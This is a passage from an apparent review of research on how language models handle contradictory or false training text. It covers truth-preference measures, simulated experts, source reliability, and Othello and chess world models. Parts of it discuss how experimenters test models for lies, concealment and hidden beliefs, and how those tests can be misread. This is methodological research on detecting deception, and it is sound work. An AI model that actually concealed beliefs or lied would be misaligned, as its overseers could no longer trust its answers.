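In a second, more direct test, Krestnikov had a single false rule store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, so that only the length of its description was meant to change. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against the one false answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. Its share against all possible false answers was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% as the number of constants increased. The models had learned less of the longer tables of constants, so they spread the probability they gave to false answers more widely, which raised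 the correct answer's share in the pairwise comparison.

In the version with one constant, the error is coherent, yet the correct answer's share was above 50% at all four model sizes, from 62.6% in the smallest to 55.6% in the largest. The rules in the main corpora show that a coherent falsehood can do as well as the truth, but evidently not every coherent falsehood does. Nobody has established which property of a rule determines whether it will.

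The paper also measured compression with gzip, a standard compression program. Across nine kinds of corpus, pair accuracy tended to be higher where gzip compressed the correct solutions better than the false ones. Four of the nine had several false rules, and adding rules both made the false text more varied and inflated pair accuracy. With the aggregate share, the relationship reversed across the five points in the table above, but five points are too few to establish this.

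Krestnikov therefore withdrew three claims: that the preference for truth grows with the length of the false system's description, that models favour coherent errors over truth, and that the advantage of truth appears at every model size. Compression may still explain truth's remaining nine-point advantage over random errors, but he now treats it as an interpretation that his experiments do not measure.

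### When a model can predict the false answer

If the length of the false rules does not matter, perhaps the predictability of the false answers does. To test this, Krestnikov built corpora in which the false answer to a multiplication is the correct product plus one of ten numbers in a fixed table. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determines which table entry is added. If the table assigns 7 to the digit 3, for instance, the false answer to 23 × 41 is 943 + 7 = 950. Harder versions use the sum of two or three last digits. In two further corpora, the false answer could be any of about 17 numbers. In one, the program chose it at random. In the other, the program chose it by a calculation on all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned this calculation.

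He trained larger models with a newer design, Qwen3, on 500,000 texts each, half of them correct, and tested them on about 2,500 new problems. A model without a preference would be expected to answer 50% to 51.3% of the problems correctly, because some errors happen to give the correct answer.

| What determines the false answer | Correct answer's share, 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
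|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| All numbers in the problem | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| Three digits | 48.8% | not tested |
| Two digits | 49.2% | not tested |
| One digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One coherent rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |

Models favor the correct answer when they can't predict the error, and the false one when a single digit reveals the error. In the second row, the false answer follows from the problem by a fixed calculation, yet models favor the correct answer as much as they do against random errors, presumably because a pattern that a model fails to learn is no different from noise. Models with 1.12 and 2.16 billion parameters gave similar results, and models trained only on correct answers scored above 96% at each of these sizes, so there was little leakage.

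When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the false answer that the problem's digit called for, the correct one held about 65% of the probability. Together with the 43.4%, this implies that roughly 43 of every 100 points of probability went to the correct answer, 24 to the predicted false one and 32 to other false answers that did not fit the digit. A model that had adopted the false system would not put so much probability on those other answers, so the 43.4% should not be read as a learned preference for a falsehood.

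The model may have been less sure of the multiplication. A fully coherent rule is at least as easy to predict as one that depends on a digit, yet it leaves the share at 50%, which also suggests that predictability alone doesn't push the share below that. Krestnikov can't settle the matter from his records because he saved only probability ratios and deleted the models. The corpora with random errors and those with predictable errors also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at multiplication.

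The results depend on a model's design as well as its size. On new problems, the correct answer's share against random errors was 45.5% for GPT-2-type models with 86 million parameters. It was 51.2% for a 413-million-parameter model of that type, within the range expected without a preference, and 56.8% for a Qwen3 model of almost the same size. The 59.0% in the main experiment therefore describes small models on problems they had already seen, and is not a general measure of how strongly language models favour truth.

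### Wikipedia with the names changed

Krestnikov also tried natural text, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. He kept half of the training text original and replaced names, dates and similar items in the other half. In the coherent version, he used the same replacements throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". In the random version, "Paris" might become "Kumamoto" in one paragraph and another place in the next.

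Models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters preferred the original paragraph in 69.5–71.5% of pairs with random replacements and in 45.9–48.7% of pairs with coherent ones. The first version of the paper presented these results as the same pattern in real text. Only the result for coherent replacements is still valid. Each of those paragraphs has only one false version, and the models did not prefer the original to it.

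The random result of 70% can't be interpreted as a preference for truth. A typical paragraph contains eight replaceable items, so it has an enormous number of possible false versions, and even a model with no such preference would give the correct version more probability than nearly any one of them. Krestnikov tried to fix the test by using paragraphs with a single replaceable item, but even these had about 2,800 possible false versions each. An 86-million-parameter model trained only on the original text should have given the correct version close to 100% of the probability but gave it 5.6%, because the small probabilities of the false versions added up to far more.

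Calculating the aggregate share requires a complete list of errors, but the list alone does not guarantee a useful result. The model must also be good enough at the task that it does not spread its probability across the listed errors.

### What a preferred answer shows about belief

Researchers often infer what a model believes from which of two answers it assigns the higher probability. *Layer of Truth* (2025) further trains pretrained models on text containing falsehoods and defines a model's belief as its preference between the true answer and one plausible false answer. This definition is reasonable when the added text contains one falsehood per fact, but risky when the errors vary.

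Suppose a model gives "Princeton" a probability of 10% as Anya Briar Forger's birthplace and divides the rest equally among the other 199 cities. Princeton is then 22 times as likely as Chicago, although the model gives 90% of its probability to wrong cities. The model has clearly learned something about Anya, since guessing would give Princeton only 0.5%. But it would be strange to say that it believes she was born there, and these probabilities would be weak evidence that answering "Chicago" is a lie.

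One of Krestnikov's corpora gives each problem one correct solution and four random false ones, so a model that matches frequencies would put 20% of the probability on the correct solution. Models with 86 million parameters put 36.1% on it, 16 points more than its frequency would predict, but gave almost two-thirds of the probability to false solutions. They favoured the correct solution in 76.3% of pairs. Reporting only one of these three results would be misleading.

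TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, has two multiple-choice scores that differ in a similar way. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) explains that the first depends on whether the single true option has the highest probability, while the second is the share of probability that goes to all the listed true answers. The second resembles the aggregate share, but the benchmark can list only some of the false answers people might give. No one knows how often each answer occurred in a pretrained model's training text either, so no one can say exactly what score to expect from a model without a preference.

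An incomplete list of answers can also put the correct one at a disadvantage. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) noted that a correct answer may lose because its probability is divided among several wordings, such as "computer" and "PC", of which the test lists only one. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this cannot change the winner if the total probability of all unlisted answers is smaller than the gap between the top two listed ones. The same check is useful for scattered errors. In the example with 12 slips, the correct solution leads one false solution by 45.8 points, and the 11 unlisted solutions total 45.8 points, just enough to cancel the lead. A tester who can't list every error could at least measure how much probability falls outside the listed answers.

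When 60% of the solutions in a corpus followed a coherent false rule, Krestnikov's smallest models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When that share rose to 80%, they preferred it in 90% of pairs. The models followed the more common answer. An experimenter who knows the correct solutions can label these outputs false, but calling them lies would require evidence that the model believes the correct rule, and its preferences suggest otherwise.

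A model's outputs also do not necessarily reveal everything it has learned. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112. They gave 80% of the training sums random wrong answers. Memorizing these answers made the networks much less accurate on new sums.

Liu and Lu then split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and kept only the strongest frequency. The filtered networks answered new sums almost perfectly, while the removed parts mainly reproduced the memorized errors. The original weights had therefore contained the correct rule, hidden by what the network had to store to fit the false answers. These networks are not language models and have no one to deceive, so the mismatch between their weights and their answers is not a lie. Liu and Lu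 also knew which pattern to look for, because mathematicians had already worked out how a similar network can add correctly.

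## Knowledge graphs described by experts with false beliefs

Unlike Krestnikov, whose corpora contain false solutions without authors, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a group of authors for *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, gave each one its own set of true and false beliefs, and generated text from those beliefs. They wanted to find out when a model that imitates the whole group will be right more often than its best-informed member.

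### One true graph and many personal ones

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail. This one has three facts:

- (Anya Briar Forger, birthplace, Princeton)
- (Anya Briar Forger, employer, Meta Platforms)
- (Meta Platforms, headquarters, Menlo Park)

The people, places and companies are the nodes of the graph, and each fact is an edge between two nodes. One could store Allen-Zhu and Li's bioS corpus in the same form. Meta Platforms is the tail of the second fact and the head of the third, so the graph implies that Anya's employer has its headquarters in Menlo Park, although no edge connects Anya to that city.

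Abreu and colleagues' graph has about 25,000 entities, 39 kinds of relation and 54,500 edges. They copied its structure from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had GPT-4o-mini replace the real names with fictional ones such as Glimmerhold and Galadron Abyss.

Each simulated expert gets its own copy of the graph. The program keeps each edge with probability c, the expert's coverage, and otherwise replaces the head or the tail with another entity of the same type. An expert may therefore believe that Anya was born in Chicago, but not that she was born in Meta Platforms. The program then writes a paragraph by picking an entity from an expert's graph and writing a sentence for each edge connected to it, such as "The birthplace of Anya Briar Forger is Chicago." The sentences come in random order, and the paragraph doesn't name the expert. As in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic setup, each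 paragraph states only what its expert believes, so its false sentences are not lies.

Abreu and colleagues test the model by having it complete sentences like "The birthplace of Anya Briar Forger is", and accept only answers that match the true graph. Every reported run starts from a pretrained model. Most fine-tune GPT-2, and the hardest task uses Llama 3.2 1B. The models could therefore already produce English before fine-tuning, but their pretraining data contained no facts about Glimmerhold.

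### How the truth wins the vote

With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

To see why, suppose that there are 50 wrong birthplaces for Anya and that the experts' errors are spread evenly among them. Princeton then appears in 20% of the statements about her birthplace, and each wrong city appears in 1.6% (0.80/50). A model that has learned these frequencies assigns the same probabilities to its answers. Greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable answer, picks Princeton. Sampling at temperature 1, which draws answers in proportion to their probabilities, picks it only 20% of the time. Abreu and colleagues likewise found that greedy answers were highly accurate, while accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to the experts' own coverage.

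Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it draws an answer. At temperature τ, the model draws an answer of probability p in proportion to p^(1/τ). Temperature has a large effect in the example.

| Temperature | Chance of answering "Princeton" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 99.8% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% |

The most common answer is likely to be true only if there are enough experts and enough possible wrong answers. Among 100 experts, about 20 know Anya's birthplace, and one or two name each wrong city. Among five experts, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody knows it, and only a 26% chance that two or more do. At 20% coverage, the true answer leads only if the errors are spread over more than four alternatives, since four would get 20% each. Relations with few possible answers may account for some of the model's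 wrong answers.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, had already proved that sampling at temperature 1 can't beat the best expert if all experts answer every question equally often. A model that fits the text of k experts perfectly learns the average of their answer distributions:

f(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)] / k

If a model gives each answer as often as the experts do, its expected accuracy is the average of theirs, so it can't be more accurate than the best expert. Sampling at a low temperature can remove this limit because it works like a vote, favoring the answer the experts give most often.

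Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, using transformers of 50 million parameters trained from scratch on records of human games alone. Models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 played at around 1,500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were less varied, and they found that stronger players did choose less varied moves in common positions. The corpus isn't controlled, because nobody recorded what the players believed, but the result does show that the voting effect doesn't depend on pretraining.

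Pretraining could have helped Abreu and colleagues' models favour the truth through resemblances between names. GPT-4o-mini chose each fictional name after seeing the new names of neighbouring entities, so names joined by a true edge may resemble each other more than names joined by a false one. A model that learned this pattern would give the truth more than its share of the probability. The accuracy at temperature 1 suggests that any such effect was small, because a large one would have raised the accuracy above the coverage. Models trained from random weights can also give the truth more than its share, as the 86-million-parameter models in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* did when the errors were random.

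### What the model believes about Princeton

If we treat the greedy answer as the model's belief, the model in the example believes that Anya was born in Princeton. At temperature 1, it names another city four times out of five, and each of those answers would contradict its belief. But temperature affects the output only after the network has computed its probabilities. The network does the same computation whether the output is "Princeton" or "Chicago", so the false answers are random draws rather than lies.

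The result of Ren and colleagues' test, which infers a belief from several neutral questions, would depend on the temperature. Under greedy decoding, if the wording made no difference, the model would answer "Princeton" every time and the test would record a belief. At temperature 1, the chance that three answers agree is 0.20³ + 50 × 0.016³, or about 0.8%, so the test would nearly always record "no belief". Experimenters who report that a model believes something should therefore also report how they sampled its answers.

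The model's 0.20 is the probability that the next paragraph will give Princeton as Anya's birthplace, and shouldn't be read as the model's confidence that she was born there. Someone who had heard all 100 experts, and knew how they make mistakes, would be almost certain that she was. An expert is 12.5 times as likely to name the true city as any particular false one (0.20/0.016). If 20 experts name Princeton and two name Chicago, the odds in favour of Princeton over Chicago are 12.5¹⁸ to one, assuming that the two cities were equally likely beforehand.

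The network might still represent the near-certain conclusion somewhere, but Abreu and colleagues did not look for it, and forming it would do little to help the model predict text in their first experiment. In Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus, a statement that follows a false one is probably false too. In Abreu and colleagues' first experiment, every expert is equally unreliable and makes errors independently, so knowing that one sentence is false doesn't help predict whether the next will be.

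Andreas's suggestion that only the imitated authors have beliefs doesn't settle the matter either. The model's greedy answers form a graph that is more than 80% correct, while each expert's graph is only about 20% correct, so the answers don't reproduce any one expert's beliefs.

### When experts share a mistake

Voting fails if the experts are wrong in the same way. If the 80 experts who don't know Anya's birthplace all believe it is Chicago, greedy decoding will output "Chicago". Similarly, Krestnikov's models did no better than chance against coherent errors. Even unsystematic errors can outweigh the correct answer if too few people know it. *REALM* (2026) fine-tunes pretrained models on labels from several annotators, and when two near-random annotators outnumber one reliable one, ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model their errors. The paper's method does better because it estimates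 how reliable each annotator is and gives the unreliable ones less weight.

Abreu and colleagues studied another remedy, in which experts write mostly about what they know. They divided the graph's edges into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert a different accuracy s for each cluster. The expert then states a fact from that cluster with probability

p = αs + (1 − α)

Experts never write about a cluster in which they are always wrong when α = 1, but at α = 0.8 they still state a fifth of their false beliefs about it. With enough experts and a high enough α, the model became almost perfectly accurate, both in the runs where the average expert knew 1% of the graph and in those where the average expert knew 10%.

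This arrangement also removes the limit that Zhang and colleagues proved, because experts no longer answer every question equally often. Suppose two experts each know a different half of the graph. Each is always right about their own half, always wrong about the other, and writes 90% of the text about their own half. Each expert is right about 50% of the facts, but a model that samples at temperature 1 will be right 90% of the time. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, the model can beat both only if the expert who writes more about a question tends to be the one who answers it better.

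How strongly experts must keep to their subjects depends on how far they share their errors. In the worst case, a fraction c of the experts know a fact and everyone else believes the same falsehood. The truth then appears more often than the falsehood only if

c > (1 − c)(1 − α)

With c = 0.10, α must exceed 0.89, and with c = 0.01, α must exceed 0.99. Abreu and colleagues present the experiment as a test of shared misconceptions, but they describe the false edges only as corrupted versions of the true ones and don't state that different experts receive the same corrupted version. If the program drew the errors separately for each expert, the errors would still have been scattered, and the task would have been easier than the worst case.

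How often experts state a belief in a model's corpus is better evidence of what the model believes than how many experts hold it. For example, if ninety experts believe that Anya was born in Chicago but rarely mention her, the few who know her real birthplace can determine what the model outputs.

### Facts that no single expert knows

In a third experiment, the experts make no errors, but each knows only one cluster. One expert might know where Anya works and another where Meta Platforms has its headquarters, so neither could say where Anya's employer is based. Abreu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 sentences that each combine two facts known to the same expert. They then asked the model to combine facts known to different experts.

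The model recalled nearly all the single facts but got only 34% of these combinations right. Always guessing the most common suitable answer for the second relation would have scored 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%, but varying the wording of the combined facts made no difference. When the model wrote the intermediate entity first, it scored over 60%.

Abreu and colleagues explain why a model might learn to combine facts. Memorizing the combined sentences takes one entry per sentence, whereas looking up two single facts and chaining them takes one entry per edge in the graph, plus a fixed overhead for the chaining. A learner biased toward simpler solutions should therefore chain lookups once the combined sentences outnumber the edges. With 80,000 combined sentences and about 54,500 edges, chaining should be simpler unless the overhead is large, yet the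 model still failed on two-thirds of the questions. Any bias toward simplicity must have been fairly weak, or the network had difficulty carrying out both lookups before producing a word.

A model may thus correctly name Anya's employer and the city where the company has its headquarters, but give the wrong city when asked where her employer is based. This error, like the wrong birth years from Allen-Zhu and Li's models, is poor evidence of concealment, because an experimenter can't assume that a model has learned what the facts in its training text imply.

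### Which of two contradictory sources prevails

None of Abreu and colleagues' paragraphs openly indicates who wrote it. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) examined whether a text's style affects which of two contradictory facts a model learns. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a pretrained model from 2023, on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had five biographies in one style and five in another, and the two sets disagreed about the person's birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They then counted how often the model gave a higher probability to the first style's version of a fact than to the second's.

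| Styles compared | First style's version preferred |
|---|---|
| Newspaper, novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report, novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper, social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling, poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper, scientific report | 50.3% |

The preferences were modest and depended heavily on the kind of fact. The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel version 80% of the time for birth dates but only 55% of the time for employers. The program had invented both versions, so neither was true, and the model's preference can't have come from knowing the right answer.

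Li and colleagues suspected that pretraining had taught the model that formal texts usually agree with other texts. To test this, they began some biographies with the names of invented newspapers and controlled how often other biographies supported each group of newspapers. The model came to prefer the group with more support, even for people who had only two biographies that contradicted each other. In the same way, they could remove the model's preference for newspaper style over novel style, and they reversed it when nine out of ten supporting biographies agreed with the novels. Because these experiments used fine-tuning, they show how such a preference could arise in pretraining, but not that it did.

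Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained one model from scratch, but their main experiments fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model. The researchers gave famous people made-up aliases and defined each alias in a short statement that began with one of two random strings, or tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched a separate set of questions and answers, so if one identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the second tag never matched the answers.

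The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about these aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently. When the researchers made the tags slightly less dependable, so that the reliable one was right for 95% of aliases, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true definitions with the other tag.

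In the version without pretraining, each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and each question asked whether that number was in a list of eight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a small Pythia model from random weights on this corpus 50 times. The effect was weak but statistically significant. The definitions stopped making a difference when training included more questions about each alias, because the model could then reach 99% accuracy without them.

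In both papers, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could also treat conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as reliable if enough other text seems to support them.

They also tested whether the pretrained model recalls a source when it answers. Linear probes on its activations during a question could not identify which tag had come with the alias's definition. The tag seems to have affected how well the model learned the definition without leaving a readable trace of its source. A probe for the speaker, as in the arithmetic experiments, might therefore find nothing even when the source has influenced the answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies a case that is easier to observe, in which 13 pretrained models receive contradictory sources in the prompt.

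### Two answers in one model

When neither source has an advantage, a model can keep both answers. *Where Knowledge Collides* further trained four pretrained models, with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters, on biographies of its 2,000 invented people. Half of these people have some biographies that contradict the others about the person's university or employer. When asked about these people, the models gave the two answers almost equal probabilities, such as 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL. Versions trained without the contradictory biographies gave the remaining answer a probability of 0.60 to 0.66.

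Small changes in wording often switched the answer. The researchers asked about each person in five ways, and for 49% to 69% of the people, depending on the model, each of the two answers ranked first at least once. A model like this might name one university when asked a neutral question and the other when the question gives it a reason to mislead. An experimenter who didn't know about the second biography could easily mistake the switch for a lie. An experimenter who controls the corpus can avoid this mistake by testing for lies only on facts that the training text never contradicts.

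The researchers converted the activations at each layer into a provisional prediction to see where the conflict arises. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the versions with and without contradictions became more certain at the same rate until about layer 40, after which the version with contradictions became less certain. The other three models showed a similar pattern. This method is less dependable in early layers, so it may have missed an earlier conflict.

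The researchers also intervened on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between positions in the text. They picked the 30 heads that contributed most to the answer the model had not given and multiplied their output by five. This switched the answer in 84% to 99% of cases, which is good evidence that the model stored both answers and that these heads help decide between them. For facts about real people and events, the same intervention worked in only 48% to 78% of cases. The researchers think real facts are harder to switch because both answers may already have appeared in the models' pretraining text, where nobody controlled how often each one occurred.

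## Othello and chess models with a known board position

The biographies in *Where Knowledge Collides* could give two conflicting universities for one person. A record of a board game can't contradict itself in this way, because the starting position and the moves so far determine what is on the board. A short program can replay the moves and list the contents of all 64 squares after each one. A model trained only on lists of moves is never shown the board, but the experimenter can compare its activations with the full position at every move.

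A model can memorize a birthplace from bioS because the text states it, but it has to work out a board position because the position changes with every move and there are far too many possible games to memorize. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) provides a benchmark of ten million chess games for comparing how well different network designs track the pieces.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, and a disc may change colour several times in a game. Four discs start in the centre, so a game lasts at most 60 moves.

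Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained transformers with eight layers and 25 million parameters from scratch on Othello games. Each move is one token, such as C5, and the input doesn't indicate that C5 is next to D5. One corpus contains about 140,000 human championship games. The other contains 20 million training games of random legal moves, so a model trained on it can learn which moves are legal but no strategy.

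The model trained on random games made an illegal move its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another model on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the model trained on random games and 9.4% on the championship model, but more than 25% on the random network.

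A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, so it may have computed the board instead of reading it from the model, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions. The random network provides partial evidence against this, because its activations also carry information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe could not derive the board from them. But the trained model might still have done only part of the computation, and might not have used what it computed.

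### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the model used the board encoded in its activations by editing that board. If E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black, without changing the list of moves. Editing one layer was not enough, because the next layer partly restored the original disc from unedited activations. They therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards.

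Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, and a program can list the legal moves exactly. If the altered board has N legal moves, the error count is the number of illegal moves among the model's N most probable moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it.

Another 1,000 edits created positions that no legal game could reach. The model averaged 0.06 errors on these positions, compared with 2.59 without the edits. A model that had learned only which moves tend to follow others would have had no examples of such boards to draw on.

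These edits test a representation more strictly than most experiments on truth directions. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted Llama's activations, they could predict only that the correct language would become more probable. When researchers edit an Othello model's representation of the board, they can predict which of several squares should become playable and which should not.

### Relabelling the squares

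Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this conclusion resulted from how the discs had been labelled. When they instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), linear probes on the same model classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

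Two moves show how the labels differ. At the start, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White replies with C6, which traps the same disc diagonally between C6 and E4 and turns it white again.

| Square | Colour after Black's C5 | Label, White to move | Colour after White's C6 | Label, Black to move |
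|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | Black | Yours | Black | Mine |
| D4 | Black | Yours | Black | Mine |
| E5 | Black | Yours | Black | Mine |
| E4 | White | Mine | White | Yours |
| D5 | Black | Yours | White | Yours |
| C6 | Empty | Empty | White | Yours |

White's move changes the colour of only one disc, D5, which is also the only disc whose label stays the same. The other discs keep their colour, but their labels change because it is now Black's turn.

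The new labels, "mine" and "yours", suit the task better because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players, so the model can learn it once.

A simplified case shows why the linear probes failed on colours. Suppose one number in the activations, m, is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another, t, is 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is then black if m and t are equal and white if they differ. The outputs of a linear probe, am + bt + c, add up to 2c over the two black cases and also over the two white cases, so the probe can't give both black cases higher outputs than both white cases. A linear probe fails on Ravfogel and colleagues' vectors before normalization for the same reason. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply m by t, which gives 1 for black and −1 for white.

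The linear colour probes had reached about 75% accuracy. On average, slightly more than half the squares are occupied, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%. The linear probes had probably detected little more than which squares were empty.

Editing the board also became simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could add the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations without any step-by-step adjustment. The model's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors when checked against the altered board. Removing a disc with the "empty" direction averaged 0.02 errors. Without an edit, the average was about 2.7 in both tests. They also found some attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves and others that attended only to the opponent's, which supports the "mine" and "yours" labels without relying on a probe.

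Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. A probe can fail because the information is missing or because the experimenter's categories differ from the model's. For example, probes trained on "true" and "false" might find little if the model instead recorded whether a statement agreed with its source's usual claims. But experimenters who try many labels may find one that works by luck, so it matters that the new labels also predicted the results of the edits.

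### Many local rules

The edits show that the model uses a representation of the board, but they don't show how it computes one. A person would replay the game move by move. An eight-layer transformer can't do this for 60 moves, because each step would need the result of the previous one, and the model has only eight layers to do them in.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, found evidence that the model combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board. When a player has just played A4 and B4 and C4 hold discs, one rule shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the opponent. The rule doesn't check who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it sometimes applies when it shouldn't, and the model then needs more layers to correct the state of those squares.

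Other rules concern legal moves. Any of 1,036 patterns of discs in a line makes a move legal, and Lin and colleagues found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search and described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fairly accurately with short logical rules.

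They then switched off the neurons that respond to one particular pattern. Away from the centre of the board, this cut the probability of the move to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of cases where a different pattern did. The effect is specific but weak, so other parts of the network must also support the same moves.

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the model has learned only a collection of such rules, although they can't rule out that it has also learned a single concise algorithm. Some readers who commented on the report questioned this contrast, arguing that an ordinary program for finding legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local tests if it were rewritten to run all its checks at once.

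The model doesn't always need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the probes got every square right and the earliest at which the predicted moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes got the whole board right, and this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be playable, so simpler cues may be enough. Yet editing the model's internal board in the second half of the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors against 1.99 without the edit. The model therefore seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

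A probe may read the correct board from the model's activations even when the model's prediction came mostly from a shortcut. Detecting the shortcut would require an intervention on that position.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report that the model also becomes less accurate late in the game, with the total probability it gives to illegal moves rising to 7.1% by move 58. They also tested games that contained an illegal move, which did not appear in its training data. After such a move, the model's activations tended to change less than usual from one move to the next. A score based on this ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

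Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer transformer developed no signal for false statements when all of its training text was true. It could learn to ignore the earlier statement, whereas an Othello model has to use the earlier moves to predict the next one. This may be why an illegal move leaves a faint trace in the Othello model.

### Other models and other rules

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained each with and without prior training on natural language. On the full set of random games, every version had an error rate below 0.1%. Prior language training often made the models worse when there were few games to learn from. Error rates were higher for predicting two moves in a row, at 2.8% to 6.2%.

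So learning to make legal moves doesn't depend on one network design. Yuan and Søgaard go further and say that their results are considerably stronger evidence that such models learn the layout of the board. They looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's, and after this mapping the activations had cosine similarities of 69% to 97%. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree.)

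But this compares the models with each other, not with the board, and two models that had learned the same statistics about moves might also match. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal predictions about a quarter of the time or more, so high similarity is evidently possible without learning the rules accurately. The embeddings of the squares are better evidence about the board. In the examples that Yuan and Søgaard show for their two best models, the embedding closest to the predicted square's was that of a neighbouring square.

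What a model learns depends heavily on its training games. Cao and colleagues describe work by Vafa and colleagues on the model trained on championship games, which sometimes accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same position. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of the model's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it went on to produce were invalid. Human experts reach only a small share of the possible positions, so a model trained on their games is less likely to learn rules that hold in every position.

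In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on two games with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two of the discs it traps, and in another, trapped discs disappear. The models represented both boards in largely the same way, and a probe trained on one game could be used to edit the board of the other almost as well as that game's own probe.

Some openings are legal under both sets of rules but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found that the middle layers record which game is being played, and that changing this record could switch the rules the model applied. Joshi and colleagues did not try this on their arithmetic model, which also had two rules for the same symbols.

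A third variant kept the rules of Othello but gave every square a different token. The model learned the same board structure in the original and relabelled versions, but a direct comparison of the probes would have missed this, because their directions had a similarity of about 0.03, no better than chance. After a single rotation of the activation space, the similarity was 0.98.

### Chess games played by people

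Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship corpus was too small. He trained two models from scratch on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the championship corpus. One model had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Both read standard game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time.

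The two models made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games they played, every game differed from all those in the training data by the tenth turn, so the models were not repeating memorized games. They also played reasonably well. The larger model scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win.

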